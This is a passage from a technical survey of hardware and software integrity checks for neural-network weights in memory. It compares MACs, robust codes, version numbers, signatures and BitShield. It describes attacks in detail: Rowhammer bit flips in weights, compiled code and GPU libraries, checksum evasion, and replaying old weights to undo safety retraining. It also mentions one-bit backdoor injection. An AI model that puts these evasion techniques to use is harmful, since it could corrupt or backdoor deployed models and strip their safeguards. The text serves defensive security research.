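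The reference values have to be longer than MAC tags. An attacker can search for a matching block on their own computers without triggering an alarm, so a 64-bit hash is too short. With SHA-256, each value takes 32 bytes. For a model with eight billion 8-bit weights in 1 MiB blocks, the list takes 244 kilobytes, which could fit on the chip. If it doesn't fit, the machine can leave the list in main memory and keep only its hash on the chip, but it then has to check the list against that hash every time it uses the list.

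*HashTag*, by Lamster, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, is a design for ordinary computer memory and is unrelated to the HASHTAG scheme for networks. Because they consider random faults, they need only a hash function that rarely gives different inputs the same output. They note that a MAC or a cryptographic hash is needed if an attacker chooses the errors. In their comparison, the secure construction takes about twice as long as the simple one when data arrive in sequence, because its last step has to wait for all the others.

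The checks so far compare as follows. In each case, the attacker can do what the column heading describes:

| Check | Knows the weights | Reads all of main memory | Overwrites main memory | Puts back an old block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust code | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| AMD code, hidden bits in main memory | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Hash, reference on the chip | holds | holds | holds | holds |
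| MAC with address and version, key on the chip | holds | holds | holds | holds |

### The AMD polynomial as a keyed tag

The polynomial AMD code is already close to a MAC. If its random symbol x moves onto the chip, x acts as a key. As in Cramer and colleagues' variant with only the random bits private, the machine also XORs a secret mask z onto the check symbol:

t = s₁·x ⊕ s₂·x² ⊕ … ⊕ s_d·x^d ⊕ z.

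If z is random and the machine uses it only once, t reveals nothing about x. Suppose the attacker replaces the data s with s′ and the tag t with t′. The check accepts them if

(s₁ ⊕ s₁′)·x ⊕ … ⊕ (s_d ⊕ s_d′)·x^d = t ⊕ t′.

At least one coefficient is nonzero, so at most d of the q possible values of x satisfy the equation. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most d/q, even after overwriting both the data and the tag. A function with this property is called a universal hash, and a universal hash with a mask is a Carter–Wegman MAC.

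The formula no longer needs the term x^(d+2). In the AMD code, that term protected against an attacker who shifts x by a chosen amount, which is impossible if the attacker can't access x. The 2006 check symbol that Cramer and colleagues broke would therefore be safe here, with x on the chip and a fresh mask for each block.

Instead of storing a separate mask for every block, a machine can use the same x everywhere and compute each mask by encrypting the block's address and version number under a second key. The guarantee then also depends on the cipher. GMAC, a widely used standard, works this way with 128-bit symbols. *SYNERGY* (Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues, 2018) reports that Intel's SGX, which protects small regions of memory called enclaves, uses 56-bit Carter–Wegman tags.

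Reusing a mask could soon let an attacker forge tags for the whole model. If the machine tags two different blocks with the same mask z, the attacker can XOR the two tags to cancel the masks, leaving an equation for x with at most d solutions. The same combination of address and version number must therefore never be used for different data under the same key.

MACs built from hash functions or chained block ciphers don't have this weakness, but *CSI:Rowhammer* (Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues, 2023) points out that they respond slowly because they process the data one step after another. The terms of the polynomial don't depend on each other, so a chip that has stored the powers of x can compute all the terms at once.

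### Old blocks and version numbers

A valid tag proves that the processor once computed the tag for that block and address, but not that the block is current. Suppose an operator replaces a model with a retrained version that refuses more harmful requests. An attacker who recorded the old blocks and their tags could write some of them back, which is called a replay attack. Every check would pass if the key is the same and the tags cover only the data and address.

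Preventing replay is complicated in general-purpose memory because a program can write to any address any number of times. The processor gives each 64-byte line its own version number and increases it with every write. Hua and colleagues calculate that SGX's 56-bit version numbers add 11% to storage and memory traffic. The chip can't hold them all, so they are stored in main memory, where an attacker can replay them along with the data and the tag.

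The usual defense against replaying old values is a tree whose root is stored on the chip. Each node authenticates the version numbers or hashes below it, so an old value no longer matches the nodes above it. Checking a value against the tree takes several additional memory reads (*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, 2026).

Weights need none of this because the machine writes each one only once, when it loads the model. A single version number on the chip can therefore cover all of them, and a block with any other number comes from a different load. Within one load, an attacker who puts back an earlier valid block only restores the correct weight values.

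*MgX* applies the same idea to the data that change. An accelerator follows a fixed schedule, so it can work out the version number of any block from a count of the models loaded and inputs processed. *GuardNN* (2020) uses one number for everything a layer writes. Hua and colleagues found that encryption and authentication together slowed an open-source accelerator by less than 1%, while the general-purpose method slowed it by 20% to 30%.

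Drawing a new key for every load stops replay, as a version number does, because old tags no longer match. Juffinger and colleagues draw a new key each time the computer starts. They don't try to stop replay within a session, so a machine that changes models without restarting would need a version number as well.

### Storage, bandwidth and waiting

The storage cost depends mainly on how much data each tag covers. The last column is for a model with eight billion 8-bit weights:

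| Tags | Extra storage | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes per 64-byte line, plus counters and tree | 26.8% | 2.1 GB |
| 8 bytes per 64-byte line | 12.5% | 1 GB |
| 8 bytes per 4 KiB | 0.2% | 15.6 MB |
| 16 bytes per 8 KiB | 0.2% | 15.6 MB |
| 16 bytes per 1 MiB | 0.0015% | 122 kB |

The first row uses Saileshwar and colleagues' figures of 12.5% for counters, 12.5% for tags and 1.8% for the tree. The MAC in the last row takes the same space as the AMD code's random and check symbols, so a MAC need not use more memory than the code.

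The drawback of larger blocks is that the machine has to read a whole block to check any part of it. *Seculator* (2022) argues that even 512-byte blocks force each layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, which is impractical for many image networks. Some designs use far larger units. According to *SeDA* (2025), one called Securator combines all the tags in a layer into one. Large blocks suit language models better, since these models read nearly all their data in long, ordered streams.

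The computation is harder to reduce. A dense model with 8 GB of weights reads all of them for each token, so at 100 tokens per second for one user, the checker has to process 800 GB per second. A circuit that handles 16 bytes per cycle at 1.5 GHz processes 24 GB per second, so keeping up would take 34 of them in parallel. If the machine generates tokens for many users at once, it reads and checks each weight only once for the whole batch.

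The accelerator also has to decide what to do while it waits for the end of a block. It can store the block in a buffer until the tag matches, or start computing and discard the result if the check fails. Qi and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated accelerator with 4-bit weights. The table gives the slowdown for the worst of ten workloads and the chance that altered weights reach the computation within the 64 permitted failures:

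| Method | Extra memory traffic | Slowdown | Buffer per stream | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-byte tag per 256 bytes | 3.1% | 6.1% | 0.25 KiB | 2⁻⁵⁸ |
| 8-byte tag per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.5 KiB | 2⁻⁵⁸ |
| 16-byte tag per 8 KiB | 0.2% | 3.1% | 32 KiB | 2⁻¹²² |
| *SILK*, medium setting | 0.2% | 3.2% | 1.5 KiB | 2⁻⁶¹ |
| *SILK*, strongest setting | 0.2% | 4.6% | 2.5 KiB | 2⁻¹²² |

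*SILK* puts short checks inside the weights, so the accelerator doesn't have to wait for the end of an 8 KiB block. Each group of 512 weights carries a 36-bit check in its lowest bits. Those bits must satisfy 36 secret linear equations whose right-hand sides depend on the key and on all the earlier data in the block. Many bit combinations satisfy the equations, so the software picks one that does little harm and adjusts later weights to compensate. On TinyLlama, a small language model, this raised perplexity by 0.07%, while writing check bits into fixed positions raised it by 29.5%.

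SANAI's hardware check was easy to evade because its equations were linear. The equations here are also linear, but satisfying them isn't enough to avoid detection. Flips that satisfy one group's equations also change the data that determine the next group's check, and an attacker can't predict the result without the key. The accelerator therefore starts computing only after one or more later checks have also passed, and releases results only after the 16-byte tag for the whole block has matched.

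In its lightest setting, *SILK* slowed the weight reads of a language model with 500 million parameters by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for a method that stores two levels of tags in memory. These results are for a small chip that reads four bytes per cycle, or about 2.4 GB per second, which is a tiny fraction of a data-centre card's bandwidth. The checker and its buffers were a quarter of the size of the accelerator. Qi and colleagues simulated the circuit in detail but didn't manufacture it.

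### Tags in the ECC chip

A standard ECC module for DDR4 servers stores data in eight chips and check bits in a ninth, which adds 12.5% to the capacity needed for data. Saileshwar and colleagues put an 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte line in the ninth chip, so the processor receives the tag with the data and doesn't need a second read.

The MAC detects errors but doesn't locate them. To survive a failed chip, *SYNERGY* stores the XOR of all nine chips elsewhere in memory. After a mismatch, the processor uses the XOR to reconstruct one chip's contents and recomputes the tag, repeating this for each chip in turn until a tag matches. This gives an attacker up to 16 chances per alteration to pass the check, which reduces the strength of a 64-bit tag to 60 bits.

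In simulations of 29 memory-intensive workloads, *SYNERGY* ran programs 20% faster than an SGX-like design that reads its tags separately. By Saileshwar and colleagues' figures, an unprotected machine was 112% faster than the SGX-like design, so *SYNERGY* reached only about 57% of unprotected speed. Much of the remaining slowdown comes from counters and trees, which weights don't need.

Juffinger and colleagues' design leaves them out, along with encryption. It stores a 56-bit MAC and eight parity bits in the ECC chip for every 32 or 64 bytes, depending on the type of memory. Each check takes 5.13 or 6.60 nanoseconds, and in simulation the average program slowed by about 0.7% and the worst by 4.2%. The extra circuits take up less than 0.01% of the processor's area. However, the tests used ordinary programs on a conventional processor, which put much less load on memory than a language model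 on a GPU does.

The processor repairs a single flipped bit and leaves larger errors to the operating system, which tries possible corrections until the tag matches. Finding five flips takes less than 300 milliseconds, but finding eight takes hours. During this search the system also accepts up to three wrong bits in the tag, which lowers its strength from 56 bits to about 41. Model weights can avoid both the slow search and the weaker tag because they are normally an unmodified copy of a file. The operating system can reload a damaged page of such a copy from disk, however many bits have flipped.

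### An accelerator chip that checks encrypted weights

Maji, Lee and colleagues built a chip that checks weights without storing tags (*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, 2023). The lowest bit of each 8-bit weight becomes a parity bit for the other seven. Software then arranges 64 weights in a grid, with one column per weight and one row per bit position, and encrypts the grid with Craft, a small cipher that processes 64 bits at a time.

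Parity alone would miss any even number of flips in a weight, but the encryption prevents attackers from choosing which bits flip. If an attacker alters one encrypted row, at least one of its 64 bits changes after decryption, which breaks the parity of the weight in that column. If the attacker alters several rows, the change goes undetected only if the flips cancel in every column. An attacker without the key has about a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of achieving this, the same as against a 64-bit MAC. An old block restored to the same address would still pass, so the key has to change whenever the model does.

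The team attacked the chip with electromagnetic pulses, which had caused wrong answers when the protections were off. They made 100,000 attempts each on the model, its inputs and its calculations, and the chip detected all of them. Like the clock-glitch tests on cipher circuits, these tests show only that the circuit works. Security against someone who can write to the memory has to come from the cipher.

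The protection added 5.9% to the chip's area and raised the energy per operation by 37%. The chip is meant for tasks such as recognizing a thumbprint on a smart card, where the model is small and the extra energy may be acceptable.

### Encryption without a tag

Encrypting the weights does not by itself reveal tampering. In *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms* (2021), Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues encrypted two small networks with different modes of the AES cipher and flipped random bits in the encrypted data. In counter mode, which XORs the data with a keystream, each flip in memory flipped the same bit of the decrypted weight, and detection was no better than without encryption.

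Other modes turn a whole 16-byte block into noise, which usually damaged the network more than the original flip. One mode, PCBC, carries the error through to the end of the file, where it corrupts padding bytes whose correct values are known. Checking the padding detected 99.4% of single flips in one network and 99.9% in the other.

Deligiannis and colleagues considered only natural faults, and an attacker can evade the padding check. In PCBC, each decrypted block Pᵢ depends on its encrypted version Cᵢ and on a value carried over from the blocks before it:

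Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ (Pᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁),

where D is decryption with the key. The carried value is the XOR of D(Cⱼ) ⊕ Cⱼ over all earlier blocks, plus a constant, and an XOR doesn't depend on order. If an attacker swaps two neighbouring blocks, those two decrypt to noise, but the carried value afterwards is the same as before. The padding is intact and the check passes. The attacker needs neither the key nor the weights.

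With 16-bit floating-point weights, turning a single 16-byte block into noise can be enough to ruin a model. Ordinary weights are below 1 in size, but nine of the 32 possible exponents give values of 256 or more, or no valid number. The block holds eight weights, so the chance that noise gives at least one of them such an exponent is 93%. Encryption therefore makes a model harder to steer but easier to ruin, since an attacker can use almost any weak memory cell to do the damage.

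### Which processors authenticate memory

Manufacturers often describe memory as protected when the hardware only encrypts it. AMD's server processors encrypt virtual machines' memory with an AES engine in the memory controller, and AMD lists a stronger 256-bit version for the EPYC 8004 and 9004 generations. The additions AMD lists for the later 9005 and 9006 generations don't include a message authentication code (MAC) for memory.

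AMD advertises memory integrity as part of SEV-SNP, its technology for isolating virtual machines. According to AMD's white paper, this feature stops a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, from replaying or remapping their memory. Wilke's thesis on such systems explains that access restrictions block attacks from other software, while encryption defends against physical attacks. Access restrictions can't detect a bit that Rowhammer has flipped.

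In October 2025, researchers used a device on the memory bus to extract encrypted data from a running server with DDR5 memory. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD replied that it planned no countermeasures because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that can also compromise the protected data's integrity.

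The Intel SGX design that Saileshwar and colleagues describe uses tags, counters and a tree, but covers only small regions of memory. Intel's newer TDX technology protects whole virtual machines and can add a MAC based on SHA-3 to its encryption. An Intel server can therefore run a cryptographic check each time it reads weights in such a machine.

There is less evidence about memory authentication on GPUs, which run most large models. The NVIDIA A6000 evidently doesn't authenticate its memory, since attackers in 2026 altered data on it without detection while error correction was on. It is unclear whether any data-centre GPU checks a MAC on its own memory. An operator can still check one in software by computing tags for blocks of weights as the model runs, but the key must be kept where other software on the machine can't read it.

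### Where robust codes still have an advantage

Robust codes don't save storage compared with a MAC, because a designer can shorten the MAC to eight bits. An attacker then has one chance in 256 of escaping detection, the same as with a quadratic code that uses eight check bits. Unlike the quadratic code, the short MAC keeps that bound when the attacker knows the weights.

Robust codes may save time, though. A MAC that takes five nanoseconds adds little to a main-memory read, which typically takes more than 100 nanoseconds. But a small memory inside the processor can respond in a single cycle, or one nanosecond at 1 GHz, so the same MAC would make each read take about six times as long. The quadratic check for eight weights uses four small multipliers in parallel and could probably finish within a cycle.

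A keyed check can be almost as simple. The chip could multiply each of the eight weights by a different secret byte, add the products and XOR a mask onto the sum. That takes eight multipliers instead of four, plus a mask for every word, stored or computed in advance. Halving the multipliers and leaving out the masks may be worthwhile for a tiny sensor or smart card, but it isn't for a server processor, where the full MAC takes up less than 0.01% of the area.

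The other advantage is that a robust code has no key. A cheap device may have no good source of random numbers and nowhere to keep a secret safe from an attacker with a probe. If its weights are private and vary enough, a robust code still limits what an attacker who injects faults from outside can do. If the weights are public, it doesn't, and a plain hash with its reference value in read-only memory is safer. The hash also needs no key, but it takes longer to compute and can't check a single word on its own.

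## What tampering would a sound check of stored weights still miss?

Even a check that never misses a changed weight proves only that the weights matched their check bits when the machine compared them. An attacker can alter the weights before the machine computes any check bits or just after the comparison, or alter the program that uses the weights.

### Changes between the check and the use

If software checks every weight once an hour, a weight that an attacker changes at a random moment goes unchecked for 30 minutes on average. In that time, a model that reads all its weights for each token and produces 100 tokens per second would produce about 180,000 tokens with the altered weight. An attacker who knows the schedule can change a weight just after it is checked, leaving a full hour until the next check.

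| How often each weight is checked | Data to check per second | Average exposure | Tokens affected on average | Tokens affected at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once a day | 93 kB | 12 hours | 4.3 million | 8.6 million |
| once an hour | 2.2 MB | 30 minutes | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| once a minute | 133 MB | 30 seconds | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| on every read | 800 GB | none | 0 | 0 |

Malicious software that can write to memory can avoid a scheduled scan by restoring the original weight before the scan reaches it. Random timing helps, but only against long attacks. If the machine checks each block at unpredictable moments, once an hour on average, a change that lasts ten minutes goes undetected with probability e^(−1/6), or 85%, while an attack that needs five hours in total goes undetected with probability e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Rowhammer attackers can't easily restore a weight, because a weak cell tends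 to flip in only one direction.

Checking weights on every read prevents undetected changes only if the model computes with the same copy of the data that the machine checked. Software on a graphics card would typically read a block once to check it and again to multiply by it, so a change between the two reads would affect the result undetected. Reading everything twice also doubles the memory traffic, which would roughly halve a language model's speed. A checker built into the accelerator avoids both problems because the checked data go directly into buffers on the chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them.

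### Changes to the program

Some engineers compile a model into a single executable file instead of running it in a framework such as PyTorch. The file holds the instructions in one section and usually the weights in another. A single flipped bit can change what an instruction does. In an example from *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the bytes 89 C3 copy a number between registers. Flipping one bit gives C9 C3, which makes the function return immediately. The layer may then leave its output at zero, so the model gives the same answer to every input. The early return also skips any checksum comparison later in the function.

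The team flipped every bit in the code of 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, flipping a single bit reduced a classifier to random guessing for 2.88% of the bits. By comparison, Yan and colleagues estimate that at most 0.01% of the bits in a model are vulnerable.

An attacker can find these code bits without knowing the weights, so keeping the weights private, which a robust code depends on, does not protect against this attack. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, trained models with the victim's architecture on substitute data, compiled them and looked for bits that, when flipped, ruined all of them. About 70% of those bits also ruined the victim, compared with 2% of randomly chosen bits. Using Rowhammer on a DDR4 module, they reduced nine executables to roughly random guessing with 1.4 flips on average and no crashes. Models with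 8-bit weights were hardly any safer.

Attackers can also target libraries that many models share. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs one bit flip and works whichever model is running. But suitable bits are rare. Yan and colleagues report that flipping a jump instruction in a library lowered accuracy in only 85 of 154,554 cases.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) tampered with library code rather than weights, because integrity checks can easily detect changes to weights. On an NVIDIA A6000, they disabled one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The scores of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The attack required write access to the card's memory, which they first gained by using Rowhammer on page tables with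 error correction off. Lin and colleagues have since attacked page tables with error correction on.

### A check that is harder to skip

BitShield, a defence Chen and colleagues propose for compiled models, adds two checks to the program. Before each layer, the program computes a checksum of its own code and deliberately crashes if the result is wrong. An attacker may be able to skip this first check with a single bit flip, so the second check builds the checksum into a calculation instead.

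For each input, the program measures how far the model's output is from giving every answer the same probability. It then calculates how changes to the last layer's weights would affect that distance. The total size of these effects stays within a range on the training data, and the program raises an alarm when an input's total falls well outside it.

The calculation needs some numbers W. The compiler stores them XORed with the correct code checksum c₀, and the running program XORs them with the checksum c* that it has just computed:

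(W ⊕ c₀) ⊕ c* = W only if c* = c₀.

If the attacker has changed the code, the two checksums usually differ. The program then uses the wrong numbers, and the result will probably fall outside the range.

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield in simulation, using published counts of weak cells in DDR4 memory. The attackers knew the model and the defence, and an attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without triggering an alarm or a crash. None of 5,000 attacks on the program code succeeded, although in nearly half of them the attacker found no usable bits to flip. Of 2,500 attacks on the weights, 187 (7.5%) succeeded. BitShield slowed the models by 2.47% on average.

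The result for code is less reliable than it looks, because the simulated attackers didn't search for combinations of flips that preserve the checksum. BitShield uses Adler-32, which adds up the bytes and also the running totals. Raising bytes 10 and 60 by 16 and lowering bytes 20 and 50 by 16 leaves both sums unchanged, and each change can be a single flip. A Rowhammer attacker would struggle to find four weak memory cells in the right places, but malicious software wouldn't need them. The tests also left out quantized models, and Yan and colleagues say BitShield fails on those that can't compute gradients.

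A hash or MAC that covers the code as well as the weights would be a stronger check and need little extra storage, since the code of one compiled ResNet-50 in these tests takes up only 43 kilobytes. The check is best placed in the memory controller, where it can also cover page tables and an attacker can't disable it by flipping a bit in a program. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend MACs to protect page tables on graphics cards.

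### Changes to scales and activations

A quantized model also depends on its scale factors. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) studied the scale that brings a layer's results back into the 8-bit range. In their example, flipping the top bit changes the scale from 134 to 6. The accelerator divides the layer's results by this number, so they come out 22 times too large, and most end up at the top or bottom of that range. When they flipped the top bit of one layer's scale at a time, accuracy fell to random guessing for more than half of the flips in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50.

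They also flipped every bit in the file of a small digit classifier built for an AMD accelerator. About a fifth of the flips crashed the program, froze the device or severely reduced accuracy. In the section holding the weights and biases, only 0.33% of flips had one of these effects, compared with 22% to 35% in the code.

Gongye and Fei warn that protecting the whole file could add a lot of overhead, since weights and biases take up only about 9% of it. That figure comes from a 5.8-kilobyte file. In a language model with billions of weights, everything else takes up a small fraction of the space, so a designer can put each scale in the same checked block as its weights. But the AMD compiler writes the scales into the instructions, so on that accelerator the check has to cover the instructions too.

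Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, are a less attractive target. Chen and colleagues point out that the model overwrites them with every input, so an attacker would have to flip the bits again each time. Language models are a partial exception because they keep results for earlier tokens in a cache, where an error can last for the rest of a conversation. A MAC with version numbers can cover such changing data, unlike check bits computed once at loading.

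### Changes made before the machine computes the check bits

When a machine loads a model, it computes check bits for whatever weights it receives. If somebody has already replaced the file, the check bits will match the replacement, and every later check will pass.

The same is true of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Attackers usually create one by tampering with the training data or process, so the backdoor is already in the weights when the publisher releases them. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an attack that adds a backdoor to a deployed model by flipping one bit. A sound check of the weights would catch that flip, but it would accept the same weight value if training had produced it.

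A digital signature protects the file from the time the publisher signs it. The publisher computes a hash of the finished file and signs the hash with a private key. The machine checks the signature with the matching public key before it computes any check bits. An attacker who alters the file on a download site or a disk can't produce a valid signature for the new contents.

The machine needs the expected signer's key in advance, because an attacker can sign a replacement file with their own key. It must also compute the check bits from the same copy whose signature it verified, or an attacker could swap the file between the two steps. An old version still has a valid signature, so the machine must separately reject outdated models.

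An operator who downloads 16-bit weights and quantizes them to 8 bits creates a new file that the publisher never signed. The operator can verify the original, convert it on a trusted machine and sign the result, but then has to keep that machine and its signing key secure.

A signature proves who released a model but not that the model is safe, so it is still valid if someone poisoned the publisher's training data. Finding a backdoor planted this way requires examining the model itself.

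### Checking only part of the model

Some checks cover only the most vulnerable layers, as HASHTAG does, or only the top bits of each weight, as RADAR does. An attacker can still search the rest of the model for bits to flip, and the SANAI tests showed how much damage flips just outside the protected part can do.

Partial checks can do well in tests. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, NeuroPots, which mainly checks planted "honey weights", stopped all attacks on the weights, while BitShield stopped 92.5%. The attackers tried to evade the defences, but a better strategy might still succeed. Checking only the sensitive parts of program code would save little work, because the vulnerable bits are spread throughout it.

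A machine can check just as little without leaving any weight permanently unprotected. If it checks a fresh random 10% of the blocks for each token, it finds a lasting change to one block after ten tokens on average. The chance that the change goes undetected for 100 tokens is about one in 38,000. The choice of blocks must be unpredictable, and the machine may output some wrong tokens before it detects the change.

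### What to do after an alarm

Correcting the damaged bits in place is often fastest, but a wrong repair can complete the attacker's change. The machine should accept a repair only if the repaired block passes a hash or MAC check.

Reloading is simpler because the original weights still exist in a file, but the machine must verify that file too. Otherwise, an attacker who has altered the file could flip any bit in memory to make the machine load it. If the weights are private and the robust code is short, allowing unlimited reloads also gives the attacker unlimited guesses at a change that the code misses.

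Stopping the machine when a check fails prevents wrong answers but makes it easy to deny service. Intel's SGX locks the processor when an integrity check fails, and the machine then needs a reboot. *SGX-Bomb* describes an attack that exploits this. A program uses Rowhammer to flip bits in its own protected memory and then reads them, which locks up the whole machine without touching another user's data. On a machine with DDR4 memory, this took 283 seconds. If any alarm stopped a shared server, any user could shut it down for everyone.

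Gongye and Fei raise a similar objection to checksums that make a machine reload the model after every fault. The harm depends on how much the machine has to reload. Suppose an attacker causes one alarm a minute. If the machine needs two minutes to restart, it never gets back into service. If it reloads all 8 GB from disk at 5 GB per second, it loses 1.6 seconds a minute, or 2.7% of its time. Fetching only the damaged 4 KiB block might take a tenth of a millisecond, which is negligible.

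A reloaded block should go to different memory, and the machine can stop using the old location, where the attacker could flip the same weak cell again. If alarms continue, the operator can suspend the other programs on the machine or move the model elsewhere. That should stop most Rowhammer attackers, who usually run code on the same hardware, though Lin and colleagues mention one attack, ThrowHammer, that works over a network.

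Unusual inputs could also set off false alarms in checks that depend on the model's behaviour. At its default setting, BitShield's behavioural check flagged none of the ordinary test images but up to 1.3% of images from unrelated collections. Chen and colleagues therefore let only a code mismatch crash the program. An exact check of stored bits avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the input.

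Gongye and Fei recommend keeping three copies and taking a majority vote for uses where neither a wrong answer nor an interruption is acceptable. With a sound check of the weights, two copies are enough if only one is damaged, because the check identifies the damaged copy and the model can keep running on the other.
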